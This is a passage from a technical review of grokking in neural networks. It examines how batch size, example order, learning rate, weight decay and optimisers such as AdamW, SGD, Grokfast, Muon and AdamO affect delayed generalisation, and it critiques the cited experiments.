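Some networks generalise and then lose the ability much later, on the same training data and at the same settings. Prakash and Martin reported this late phase, called anti-grokking, in 2026. Verma looked for it by training the 0.82-million-parameter transformer for 20,000 epochs, about 200,000 steps, with five seeds at each of four decay strengths. All five networks still generalised at the end at λ = 0.1, compared with four at λ = 0.5, three at λ = 1 and four at λ = 2.

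In the run that Verma followed most closely, at λ = 1, test accuracy eventually fell to 46 per cent. The attention heads became alike around the time of generalisation, then diverged, and were nearly identical again by the end. This makes the late failure look like a slow version of collapse, but test accuracy alone can't confirm that. If training accuracy also fell, decay may have been destroying the solution, but if it stayed high, the network had instead gone back to memorising.

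Four losses in 20 runs are too few to establish Verma's view that the losses are concentrated at stronger decay. If decay strength made no difference, there would still be a 28 per cent chance that all four fell outside the λ = 0.1 group. A final measurement can also make a brief dip look like a lasting loss. Dips were common in Hampton and colleagues' transformers, most of which recovered.

Shorter experiments would miss the problem. Truong and colleagues followed five networks for 5,000 steps after generalisation, about a fortieth of the length of Verma's runs. They saw no sign of a return to memorising and concluded that the change was irreversible.

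It isn't clear how an experimenter could detect the late collapse in advance. Prakash and Martin diagnosed the late phase from the share of unusually large values in the spectra of the weight matrices. In the closely followed run, Verma found that this share changed by epoch 500, when the network was starting to generalise, and then stayed much the same through the collapse. In that run, at least, it couldn't be used to tell whether a network that had started to generalise was about to collapse.

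## What batch size does to the delay

Changing the batch size changes the gradient noise in each step and the number of steps in an epoch. Because weight decay acts at every step, it also changes the amount of decay in an epoch. A larger batch can therefore shorten the delay in steps but lengthen it in epochs. Measured in steps, larger batches slow generalisation exponentially according to one theory and speed it up according to another. Batch-size experiments directly support the second theory, but only for Adam with coupled decay. Networks also grok at full batch, so gradient noise isn't a general requirement.

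### Noise, steps and decay

With D training examples, the decay per epoch is roughly ηλD/B, so doubling B at fixed η and λ halves it.

Under the shrinkage law, the delay in steps depends on η, λ and the weight norms but not directly on B. For addition modulo 97 with λ = 1, the law gave a delay of about 1,150 steps. The table converts this delay into epochs, assuming the weight norms at other batch sizes are the same as those measured at B = 512. The last column gives the λ that would keep the decay per epoch at its B = 512 level.

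| Batch size | Steps per epoch | Predicted delay in steps | Predicted delay in epochs | λ for equal decay per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 74 | 1,150 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 10 | 1,150 | 115 | 1 |
| 4,704 (full batch) | 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 10 |

Comparing batch sizes at equal decay per epoch would require λ = 10 at full batch. Verma's transformers collapsed at that strength, and those of Truong and colleagues failed at λ = 5. Raising η in proportion to B also keeps the decay per epoch constant, but it means changing both η and B instead of B alone. With plain SGD and small steps, the weights then follow roughly the same path over each epoch.

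### How counting in epochs can reverse a result

Which batch size generalises sooner can depend on whether the delay is measured in steps or epochs. In a hypothetical example, a network generalises after 3,000 steps (41 epochs) at B = 64 and after 1,840 steps (184 epochs) at B = 512 on the same task. The larger batch is 1.6 times as fast in steps, but the smaller batch is 4.5 times as fast in epochs.

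More generally, if the number of steps is proportional to B^−a, the number of epochs is proportional to B^(1−a). If a is between 0 and 1, larger batches need fewer steps but more epochs. Smaller batches need fewer of both only if a is negative, and larger batches only if a is above 1.

The choice of unit also affects laws that leave out batch size. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted the generalisation times of 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers. The time was proportional to

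H^−0.27 D^−2.04 η^−0.50 λ^−0.64,

where H is the network's width and D the size of the training set. At a fixed batch size, an epoch contains more steps when D is larger. An exponent of −2.04 for a time in epochs would therefore become −1.04 for the same time in steps. The first would mean that doubling the data makes generalisation four times as fast, and the second only twice as fast.

Early training is especially easy to misread. In *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, Shehper and Vaswani (2026) compared five batch sizes on addition modulo 97. They scored how closely the output layer's weights line up with the signals entering it. The score starts at about 0.5 and rises as the weights and signals concentrate on the same few directions. With large batches, the score dipped during the first few epochs and then recovered, but with small batches there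 was no visible dip. They attribute the dip to a few large updates pushing the weights out of alignment.

Another possibility is that small-batch networks go through the same dip too quickly for the plot to show it. At B = 64, a network makes 74 updates in its first epoch, as many as a full-batch network makes in 74 epochs. A plot against updates would distinguish the two explanations. The comparison doesn't include the delay at each batch size, so it can't show whether the dip matters for generalisation.

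### Grokking without gradient noise

Grokking does not require gradient noise, since the one-layer transformers of Nanda and colleagues and of Varma and colleagues grokked at full batch. Slingshots could still have disturbed the weights of those transformers, but not those of Kumar and colleagues' shallow network, which grokked with plain gradient descent.

The noise from small batches may still help. In their original experiments, Power and colleagues found that small batches let networks generalise from less data, but they didn't measure whether small batches also shortened the delay.

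### Noise as a way over a barrier

The deep linear network of Ersoy and Wiesner can remain in a state where it ignores a feature of the data, even when a state that uses the feature exists (the previous section derived when this happens). The loss is higher between the two states. Gradient descent can't climb this barrier, but random errors in the batch gradients can occasionally push the network across it.

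For the average waiting time τ, they borrow a formula from the theory of chemical reactions:

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE/T, with T proportional to η/B.

Here ΔE is the effective height of the barrier, and T measures the strength of the noise. Each SGD step adds noise with a variance proportional to η²/B, and a given stretch of training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated variance is proportional to η/B.

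According to the formula, the barrier lengthens the wait by a factor that grows exponentially with batch size. If that factor is 10 at B = 64, it is 100 at B = 128 and 100 million at B = 512. Full-batch training has no noise, so the formula predicts an infinite wait. Doubling both η and B should leave the factor unchanged.

To test the idea, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained networks with a decay penalty strong enough to remove a feature, then continued training with a lower penalty. With η = 0.08 and B = 64, a network without the weaker of two features took about 5,500 epochs to learn it. A network that had lost both needed more than 10,000 epochs in total, while one with ordinary random starting weights learned both in about ten. The experiments therefore show how long a network can stay trapped, but not that networks normally get trapped.

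The main quantitative evidence is a fit over five learning rates (η) between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds at each. The logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991). However, the batch size B was 64 throughout, so the exponential slowdown at large batches is inferred from the learning-rate results. Ersoy and Wiesner list it among the predictions still to be tested.

The fit is also weaker evidence than its score suggests. A wait proportional to 1/η, with no barrier, would still score about 0.91 on the same five learning rates. The measured 0.991 favours the exponential law, but five points are too few to rule out other curves.

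### Problems with the escape experiments

The escape law does not easily explain the 5,500-epoch wait. That run used η = 0.08, 160 times the lowest learning rate in the fit (0.0005), so the barrier's term in ln τ should be 160 times smaller than at that rate. Even if the barrier made the wait a million times longer at η = 0.0005, it would add only about 9 per cent at η = 0.08. Nearly all of the 5,500 epochs would have to come from τ₀, the part of the wait that doesn't depend on the barrier.

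The text gives the penalty for these runs as 0.32, though a figure caption gives 0.03. The weaker feature has strength 0.8, and the previous section's calculation shows that ignoring it gives a lower total loss when the penalty is above about 0.295. At 0.32, noise should therefore push the network back to ignoring the feature more easily than it pushed the network to learn it.

A third experiment came closer to ordinary grokking. Training error levelled off early, and test error fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs. The experiment used 25 training examples and a batch size of 64, so unless the batches contained repeated examples, each one held the whole training set and there was no gradient noise to drive an escape.

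None of this rules out noise-driven escape in some networks. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms, and the full-batch results support that suggestion. A direct test of noise-driven escape would hold η fixed, vary B and check whether the waiting time grows exponentially with B.

### A theory in which larger batches need fewer steps

Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, reach the opposite conclusion about steps. They treat the parameter norm as a quantity that drifts downwards while noise jostles it. The delay is the average time it takes to fall from ρ_M, its value at memorisation, to ρ_G, its value at generalisation:

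delay ≈ (s/ηλ) ln(ρ_M/ρ_G) + c₁/(Bλ) + c₂/λ².

Here ρ_M and ρ_G are the values the norms would have without noise. The first term is the shrinkage law with an extra factor s, the typical size of √v̂. The factor s appears because the theory covers Adam with coupled decay, which divides the shrinkage by √v̂ too.

Batch size enters mainly through s. The average squared gradient is approximately ḡ² + σ²/B, where ḡ is the true gradient of a weight and σ² is the variance between individual examples. After memorisation ḡ is small, so noise dominates and

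√v̂ ≈ σ/√B.

A larger batch therefore makes Adam divide by a smaller number, so the same λ shrinks the weights faster. With four times the batch size, each step shrinks them about twice as much, so the first term halves. But each epoch has a quarter as many steps, so the delay in epochs doubles.

The other two terms also become smaller at large batch sizes, but they don't cause the speed-up. In the regime that Luo and colleagues describe, c₁ is negative because a little noise lets the network memorise at a smaller norm, leaving less to shrink. If s has the same value throughout the calculation, c₂ is negative too. Both terms therefore represent noise shortening the delay, an effect that large batches weaken. In this theory, as in the escape account, noise can help, but for Adam a larger effect in the opposite direction outweighs that help.

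The table shows what each account implies for an increase in batch size from 64 to 512 when the training set is much larger than either batch. The last row assumes that the barrier makes the wait ten times longer at a batch size of 64.

| Account | Change in steps | Change in epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage law with decoupled decay | None | 8 times as many |
| Diffusion account, first term only | 2.8 times fewer | 2.8 times as many |
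| Escape account | 10 million times as many | 80 million times as many |

All three accounts predict that networks trained with smaller batches generalise in fewer epochs. An experiment that finds this result therefore can't distinguish between the accounts unless it also measures the size of the reduction.

### Where the diffusion formula applies

Luo and colleagues derive their formula for small learning rates and large batches, and state that it doesn't directly apply when η/B is large. The √B effect also has an upper limit, because it requires noise to dominate the true gradient, which it no longer does as B approaches the full training set. The range of useful batch sizes between these limits may be wide or narrow, depending on how small the true gradient becomes after memorisation.

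The restriction to coupled decay matters more, because most of the transformers in earlier sections used AdamW. With AdamW, √v̂ doesn't affect the shrinkage, so the first term has no √B factor. Larger batches might still help these models by making the useful part of each gradient update more consistent, but the formula doesn't include that effect.

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on two tasks, combining permutations of five objects and adding modulo 127. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units, and the standard settings were η = 0.001, λ = 0.0001 and B = 100. They varied the batch size, learning rate and decay strength on both tasks, with ten runs per setting, and report that the delay in steps followed the predicted curves. The escape account has no such direct test of how batch size affects the delay. However, the match is a less strict test than a forecast would be, because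 the formula's constants depend on the task and the theoretical curves are fits.

Some published batch-size comparisons are of little use here because of how researchers chose the settings. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) includes accuracy curves for modular multiplication at batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024, with two learning rates. The researchers note that aggressive tuning of batch size and learning rate can suppress or delay grokking. They deliberately looked for settings where it persists, so their curves can't show how often changing the batch size removes it.

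### Memorisation time and generalisation time

Batch size can also change the delay by changing how quickly a network memorises. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. To measure memorisation on its own, the researchers trained transformers on random labels containing as many bits of information as a modular division training set. They then compared the time to fit these labels with the time to generalise on division.

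Small transformers showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set, because they generalised before they could have memorised it. Larger transformers memorised and generalised faster, but memorisation sped up more. Consistent grokking began near the size at which memorisation became faster than generalisation. Across ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, this predicted size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the observed size, though grokking typically began with about a third fewer parameters than predicted. Both sizes grow with the modulus, which accounts for part of the correlation, but the predicted size still matched the onset better than the modulus alone did.

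The memorisation time grew roughly as

T_mem ∝ e^(γf),

where f is the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the labels would fill, and γ sets how steeply the time rises. The researchers estimated the capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter. With modulus 113, the training set holds about 43,300 bits. A transformer with 146,000 parameters can store about 114,700, so f is 0.38.

### Larger batches memorise faster

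The researchers then repeated the random-label experiment with batches of 128, 512 and 2,048 and at full batch, with 45 runs at each batch size within the range of f that they analysed. The number of runs that reached 99 per cent training accuracy within 5,000 epochs rose with batch size, from 5 to 18, 23 and 31. The networks with batches of 128 did worse than the full-batch networks even though they made between 185,000 and 375,000 updates in that time, compared with 5,000 at full batch.

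The fitted γ fell from 17.6 with minibatches to 7.2 at full batch. At f = 0.38, this reduces the factor e^(γf) from about 780 to 15. The two memorisation times may not differ by as much, because the constant in front of the exponential can also change with batch size. The fits rely on a statistical model of the runs that never finished, but the raw counts show the same trend.

To explain the exponential, the researchers suggest that the examples interfere with one another. An update that improves one example can damage others, because they share the same weights. Suppose that protecting each of n stored examples rules out c of the P directions in which the weights can move. The fraction of an update's squared length that survives is then, on average,

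(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P),

so learning slows exponentially as the number of examples per parameter rises. If noise adds further damage in proportion to 1/√B, γ should follow a constant plus a term in 1/√B. The best fit was γ = 3.98 + 319/√B. It has two adjustable constants and only three batch sizes behind it, but it came close when extended to full batch, giving 7.3 to 8.7 against the measured 7.2.

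AdamW and strong decay (λ = 1 in these runs) may also explain part of the result. When noise dominates, AdamW divides the useful part of the gradient by σ/√B, so a smaller batch weakens that part of the update. Decay still removes the same fraction of the weights per step, so it becomes stronger relative to learning. The researchers found that γ rises with decay strength, which fits this explanation, but separating the two effects would require batch-size runs with λ close to zero.

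### What these results mean for the escape account

If memorisation depended on noise pushing the network over barriers, γ should be proportional to B/η, so raising B from 128 to 2,048 would make γ 16 times larger. In the fitted formula, γ instead falls from about 32 to 11.

Varying the learning rate gives a second check. For the transformer with f = 0.38, lowering the learning rate tenfold raised the average memorisation time from 814 to 1,507 epochs. An escape law would raise the factor of several hundred to its tenth power. The experiment used only two seeds, and the time at an intermediate learning rate was lower than both of these, but random variation could not plausibly hide a slowdown that large.

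This is good evidence that these transformers don't memorise random labels by crossing barriers. It is weaker evidence about grokking, because Ersoy and Wiesner address how a network reaches a better solution after stalling, which the batch experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* didn't measure. The transformers also used dropout, so even the full-batch runs had some noise.

### A shorter delay without faster generalisation

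Slower memorisation can shorten the delay by itself, as it may have done in the runs with larger moduli. Suppose a smaller batch in the addition example postponed memorisation from step 840 to step 1,500 but left generalisation at step 1,840. The delay would fall from 1,000 to 340 steps, although the network would take just as long to answer unseen examples correctly. If memorisation took until step 1,840 or later, there would be no delay.

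Smaller batches slowed the memorisation of random labels so much that a plot of the delay alone could make them look like a fix for grokking. In the terms of *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, if memorisation is slower, grokking would start at a larger transformer size, and some transformers that grok at full batch might generalise without a delay at B = 128. Whether they do also depends on how batch size changes T_gen, which those experiments don't establish.

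How researchers measure training accuracy can shift the delay in the same way. In the random-label runs, the researchers scored each batch before the network learned from it, with dropout on. Scoring the same networks at the end of each epoch with dropout off shortened the measured memorisation times by a factor of 2 to 14. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different delays for identical training runs. Reporting T_mem and T_gen separately, in steps as well as epochs, would avoid most of this confusion.

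### The order of the examples

Two training runs can have the same batch size and weight decay but use their examples in a different order. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 9,973 using 300,000 pairs, 0.3 per cent of all possible pairs. Every run used AdamW with weight decay λ = 0.1, batches of 256 and the same starting weights.

| Order of the training pairs | Outcome |
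|---|---|
| New random order every epoch | Memorised, but 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 659 |
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, repeated | 99.5% test accuracy at epoch 487 |
| Sorted by the correct answer, repeated | Chance accuracy on both training and test pairs |

With plain SGD, the source of the difference is visible in two consecutive steps. If the network first takes a step on a batch with loss L₁, the gradient of the next batch's loss L₂ becomes approximately

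∇L₂(θ) − ηH₂∇L₁(θ),

where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of L₂. The first part is what the second batch would contribute on its own. The second part depends on which batch came before it. When the order changes every epoch, these extra parts point in varying directions and largely cancel. When the order repeats, they can accumulate. Adam changes the size and direction of each step, but the same kind of interaction remains.

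LeDoux estimated that order-dependent effects made up more than 80 per cent of each epoch's gradient norm under all four orders, including the reshuffled one. Their size therefore doesn't explain which networks generalised. LeDoux argues that a repeated order does so by pushing the weights consistently towards particular frequencies, from which the network can build a general solution. In the run sorted by remainders, the strongest frequency in the input weights was 101 by the third epoch, as expected from dividing 9,973 by 99.

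The experiment doesn't separate the effect of batch order from the effect of which pairs share a batch. Repeating one order also puts the same pairs together in almost every batch, and this alone could matter. Shuffling the order of fixed batches would show which is responsible. LeDoux also ran only one seed with the reshuffled order, compared with six for each of the two successful orders, where 11 of the 12 runs generalised within 700 epochs.

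The effect was much smaller in a more typical grokking task. With modulus 97 and 26.5 per cent of the pairs used for training, the network also generalised with reshuffling, and repeating the order made it only about 20 per cent faster in a single seed. Order may matter most when the training set is barely large enough, or too small, for the network to generalise from reshuffled batches.

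## How the optimiser and learning rate move the useful range

The effect of a weight-decay value such as λ = 1 depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. The learning rate determines how much of each weight the decay removes per step, and the optimiser determines how strongly the training gradient can counteract this shrinkage. With λ = 1 and η = 0.001, one team found that every AdamW run generalised, while in every SGD run the weights shrank to nearly zero. A new optimiser can therefore easily appear faster than an old one whose settings were poorly chosen.

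### Four outcomes of training

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) mapped how learning rates and weight decay change the outcome of training. They sorted runs by when accuracy first passed 90 per cent.

| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Accuracy on unseen examples does too | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
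| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Most of the maps come from a toy network that adds whole numbers from 0 to 9. It represents each number a by a trainable vector Eₐ, adds the two vectors, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 isn't. If training makes E₆ + E₈ equal to E₅ + E₉, the decoder receives the same input for both and gets the unseen sum right. The network therefore generalises if its vectors become evenly spaced, and memorises if the decoder learns each sum separately before that happens.

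Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the vectors and the decoder separately, each between 0.00001 and 0.01. The network memorised the training data when the decoder learned quickly and the vectors slowly. With fast vectors and a very slow decoder, it generalised, but late, because the decoder took so long to learn. Comprehension required the vectors to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

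They then fixed the vectors' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. A decoder with a high learning rate memorised under weak decay and ended in confusion under strong decay. Grokking lay between memorisation and comprehension on every map, so they regard it as a symptom of badly chosen settings.

A transformer trained on addition modulo 53 behaved similarly to the toy network, except that moderate decay on its decoder greatly sped up generalisation. Heavy dropout removed the delay, and the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps.

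Some of the boundaries on these maps come from the step limits. With small steps, halving both learning rates roughly doubles the number of steps a run needs. A gap of 600 steps becomes 1,200, so the run counts as grokking instead of comprehension. A run that generalised at step 60,000 misses the limit and counts as memorisation. The boundary with confusion under strong decay is less likely to be an artefact of the step limits, because a collapsed network doesn't recover with more steps.

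### Changing only the learning rate

Truong and colleagues varied the learning rate η for addition modulo 97 while keeping λ = 1. The last column of the table shows what the times would be if halving η doubled them, starting from the result at η = 0.001.

| η | Average steps to generalise | Successful runs | Steps if proportional to 1/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 5 of 5 | 880 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 5 of 5 | 1,760 |
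| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 5 of 5 | 3,520 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 5 of 5 | 8,800 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 4 of 5 | 17,600 |

Cutting the learning rate tenfold from 0.001 made generalisation 57 times slower. Truong and colleagues read the results as support for a law in which generalisation time scales with 1/η, where η is the learning rate, because a linear fit against 1/η explains 92 per cent of the variation. But that fit predicts negative generalisation times at the two highest learning rates.

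They suggest that the norm at memorisation may also depend on η. This can't account for much, because under the delay law the delay grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of squared norms. That ratio would have to rise from about 10 to several hundred thousand to add a further factor of nearly six. Something else must change with the step size. One candidate is gradient noise, which has less effect at small η. Another is Adam's running averages, which cover a fixed number of steps and so a shorter stretch of the path when η is small. The experiment doesn't separate their effects.

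The same team's results show that the time to generalise doesn't depend on ηλ alone. Networks trained with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 generalised after 12,700 steps on average, but those with η = 0.0001 and λ = 1 took about eight times as long, even though the product is the same. Lowering η slows learning as well as weight decay, whereas lowering λ slows only the decay.

### Coupled and decoupled decay

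Momentum speeds up coupled decay by a factor of about 1/(1 − β) but leaves decoupled decay unchanged, so at β = 0.95 the same λ acts about 20 times faster when coupled.

Kim compared coupled and decoupled weight decay in a linear model with η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95. In directions where the weights don't affect the training predictions, coupled decay shrank the weights by 0.208 per cent per step and decoupled decay by 0.010 per cent, a ratio of 20.8. At those rates the weights halve in about 330 steps with coupled decay and 6,900 with decoupled decay.

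Coupled decay also has a maximum speed. If ηλ is above (1 − √β)², the weights overshoot zero and oscillate, and the oscillations shrink by the factor √β per step however large λ is. At β = 0.95, this happens once ηλ passes 0.00064, and the weights then shrink by about 2.5 per cent per step.

Adam divides coupled decay by √v̂, so its effective strength is roughly λ/√v̂. Momentum doesn't multiply the decay, because Adam's running average of the gradient uses weights that add up to one. If a weight's gradients are typically 0.0001, coupled decay with λ = 0.0001 shrinks it about as fast as AdamW with λ = 1. This probably explains why Luo and colleagues could use λ = 0.0001 with coupled decay on tasks where AdamW experiments often use values near 1.

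That strength rises as the network memorises and its gradients shrink, so no single factor can convert between the two kinds of decay throughout training.

### SGD and AdamW at the same settings

Truong and colleagues compared SGD and AdamW on addition modulo 97, using the same learning rate (η = 0.001) and weight decay (λ = 1). All five AdamW runs generalised. None of the five SGD runs even memorised the training set, and the squared norm of their weights fell to about 0.0001, compared with 233 under AdamW. Five more SGD runs with twice the weight decay failed in the same way.

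The difference arises because AdamW rescales small gradients. Under SGD, a weight of size 0.1 can keep its size under decay of λ = 1 only if its gradient averages 0.1, which is very large for one weight among hundreds of thousands. Under AdamW, a small but consistent gradient can move the same weight by about 0.001 per step, ten times the 0.0001 that decay removes.

Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking requires an optimiser that separates memorising from shrinking the weights, as AdamW does. Their test doesn't support such a general claim, because they didn't adjust the learning rate for SGD. Lowering λ alone wouldn't have been enough, because at λ = 0.001 and η = 0.001 decay would take about 690,000 steps to halve the weights. SGD needs a higher learning rate as well as weaker decay, and Manir and Rupa's networks without attention grokked under SGD with settings of that kind.

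### A fairer comparison of architectures

In Manir and Rupa's experiments, the four-layer network without attention did best at λ = 0.001 under SGD, and the transformer did best at λ = 5 under AdamW. Much of this 5,000-fold gap comes from differences in learning rate and momentum. The learning rate η was 0.03 for SGD and 0.001 for AdamW, so the values of ηλ differ only 167-fold. SGD also had momentum of 0.9. If its weight decay passed through the momentum, as is usual for SGD, decay shrank the weights by 0.03 per cent per step, compared with 0.5 per cent under AdamW, a 17-fold difference.

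AdamW's rescaling could also explain why the nominal λ values are so far apart. If the typical gradient was about 0.0002 per weight, λ = 0.001 under SGD and λ = 5 under AdamW would give the same balance between learning and decay. Manir and Rupa give a similar explanation, but they don't report gradient sizes that could confirm it.

The choice of settings also affected which architecture grokked faster. The ratio of the transformer's delay to the other network's took three values.

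| Settings | Network without attention | Transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early runs with poorly matched settings | – | – | 2.18 |
| Customary settings for each network | 45,600 steps | 50,800 steps | 1.11 |
| Best decay found for each network | 26,800 steps | 50,800 steps | 1.90 |

In the abstract, Manir and Rupa report the ratio of 1.11 as evidence that the gap largely disappears under matched settings, but later in the paper they replace it with 1.90. They say the transformer's weight decay was too weak in the earlier comparison. However, the transformer's average delay was the same at both strengths, so the ratio rose only because the other network sped up.

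Even the ratio of 1.90 is uncertain, because the transformer's five delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps and their average could easily be off by 17,000. On modular multiplication the ratio was 1.42. The two networks also used different optimisers throughout, so none of these figures isolates the effect of architecture.

In the same study, the ranking of two activation functions (the nonlinear functions that a network applies to its units' signals) reversed more sharply between settings. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.002 and width 256, two of five networks using ReLU generalised, but none of five using GELU did. With η = 0.03, λ = 0.0005 and width 512, all ten networks generalised, and the GELU networks did so more than four times as fast as the ReLU networks.

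### Grokfast

Grokfast changes the gradient before the optimiser uses it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, start from the idea that rapidly changing gradients drive memorisation and slowly changing ones drive generalisation. Their first version stores the last w gradients and adds their average, multiplied by a factor a:

ĝ = g + a × average(last w gradients).

With a = 5, a steady gradient becomes six times larger, while one that keeps reversing direction barely changes. Adam would cancel a sixfold increase in the whole gradient, so the benefit must come from strengthening the steady part relative to the rest. A second version replaces the stored gradients with a single running average, μ ← αμ + (1 − α)g, and needs about one-fiftieth of the memory.

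The main test used a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97. The baseline reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs after 39,890 steps. Grokfast with a = 5 and w = 100 took 2,940 steps, and switching it on only after memorisation cut this to 1,920. Using the averaged gradient without the current one failed. Adding weight decay of 0.01 to the 2,940-step version cut the total to roughly 790 steps, a 50-fold speed-up. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so computing time fell about 20-fold.

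The baseline had no weight decay. Lee and colleagues searched 28 combinations of a and w for their own method, Grokfast, but report no comparable search for the baseline. They also tried the best-performing weight decay without Grokfast and found training unstable, but that value is a hundred times smaller than the λ = 1 common in AdamW experiments.

Their result on handwritten digits raises a similar doubt. The delay fell 22-fold with a = 0.1 and weight decay of 2. This value of a strengthens a steady gradient by only 10 per cent, so if the baseline had weaker decay, the stronger decay probably caused most of the reduction.

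In the forum post *A Simple Method for Accelerating Grokking*, an ordinary baseline with weight decay generalised on modular arithmetic in about 2,000 steps. Grokfast without weight decay took about as long, although the two results come from different code. The post's method trains normally until training accuracy reaches 99 per cent, then adds 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With both methods tuned in the Grokfast code, this penalty was faster than Grokfast on addition and subtraction and tied with it on multiplication. Grokfast didn't solve division within the 2,000-step limit.

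The added penalty is coupled weight decay that starts late. If the optimiser is Adam, this decay becomes very strong once the training gradients are close to zero. That would make the method fast, and could also explain why accuracy became unstable after the networks generalised.

### Muon

Muon is an optimiser that treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. It keeps a running sum B of past gradients, with older ones fading, and writes it as B = UΣVᵀ. Here the columns of U and V are directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each. Muon then replaces all these strengths with 1:

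W ← W − ηγUVᵀ,

where γ is a fixed factor that depends on the matrix's shape. Directions with weak gradients therefore move as far as those with strong ones. In practice, a few rounds of matrix multiplication give a close approximation to UVᵀ.

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on small tasks, mostly modular arithmetic, with three versions of the softmax. The average time to 95 per cent accuracy was 153 epochs with AdamW and 103 with Muon. They gave both optimisers equivalent nominal weight decay but report no learning-rate search for either.

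With the same η and λ, weight decay can be stronger relative to the updates under Muon than under Adam. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the typical entry of UVᵀ is about 0.09, so Muon moves each weight by about 0.09η, while Adam can move it by η. This makes the relative decay up to 11 times stronger under Muon, unless the implementation corrects for the difference in update size.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, varied the learning rate for both optimisers on addition modulo 97, with four seeds per setting. The table gives the average step at which test accuracy first reached 95 per cent and the step after which it never fell below that level.

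| η | AdamW, first reached | Muon, first reached | AdamW, stayed | Muon, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 (3 of 4 runs) | 5,481 | 7,633 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 1,856 | 6,044 | 4,744 |
| 0.003 | 838 | 881 | 7,769 | 6,631 |

At their best learning rates, AdamW and Muon reached first crossing equally fast. Tripling AdamW's learning rate from 0.001 saved far more steps than switching to Muon. Muon reached lasting generalisation sooner than AdamW at each learning rate, but this advantage may depend on the task. On subtraction, tested at a single learning rate, Muon took 8,925 steps and AdamW took 5,850.

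Wang also tested which part of Muon matters. Without the shape factor γ, networks generalised after 1,744 steps, slightly sooner than the 1,856 with full Muon. With γ but without equalising the strengths, they took 3,088 steps, longer than the 2,372 with AdamW. The equalising step is therefore the useful part. A cruder version of that step, with one round of multiplication instead of five, reached 95 per cent accuracy sooner still, but accuracy later fell sharply in six of eight runs.

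### Decay that varies during training

If decay matters mainly after memorisation, an optimiser could save time by strengthening it at the right moment. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (Pandey, 2026) tried to find that moment by tracking the variance of a transformer's attention scores, which determine how much attention each input symbol receives. Pandey treats this variance as analogous to specific heat, which peaks when a material changes phase.

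Once training accuracy reaches 99 per cent, the method sets the decay for each epoch to

λ_t = 0.1 + max(0, Z_t − 2).

Z_t is the latest change in the variance, measured in standard deviations from its recent average. Weight decay stays at 0.1 unless the variance jumps unusually fast, and reached a peak of around 1 in the experiments.

Over ten seeds on addition modulo 97, the average time to generalise fell from 4,313 to 4,056 epochs, or 6 per cent. Eight seeds improved and two got worse. Three statistical tests gave p-values of 0.049, 0.060 and 0.109, so the gain could be due to chance. A variant that began tracking the variance at the start of training gave no improvement on average.

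The baseline used λ = 0.1 throughout, with η = 0.0003, so decay removed only 0.003 per cent of each weight per step. Pandey didn't test stronger constant decay, and acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the benefit of the signal from that of extra decay. Truong and colleagues' learning-rate results suggest that, at this learning rate, a model with a constant λ = 1 would generalise after very roughly 15,000 steps, or 1,500 epochs. If that carries over to Pandey's slightly larger transformer, raising λ throughout training would save about ten times as many steps as timing the increase.

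### Treating the length and direction of the weights separately

AdamO, an optimiser from Chen, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics*, splits each gradient into a part along the weight vector, which changes its length, and a part at right angles, which changes its direction. Adam's rescaling applies only to the directional part. The length gets a simpler update with its own learning rate η_r, which falls when the gradient is changing quickly, and decay acts through that rate:

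w ← (1 − η_rλ)w.

AdamW's weight decay multiplies all the weights by a single number, 1 − ηλ, which changes their length but not their direction, so it is also radial-only, although Chen and colleagues use that term to contrast this decay with AdamW's. The method differs from AdamW in its separate learning rate and its separate treatment of the gradient.

AdamO generalised later than AdamW on addition modulo 97. With a nominal λ of 1, it passed 95 per cent test accuracy at epoch 2,785, compared with 2,508 for AdamW. Its final accuracy was 99.13 per cent against 99.02, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that stricter control of the weights delays generalisation but gives a more robust solution. They report no search over settings for this task. The same λ may also have shrunk the weights at quite different speeds, because decay acts through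 η_r in AdamO and η in AdamW.

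## Batch size and weight decay in language-model training

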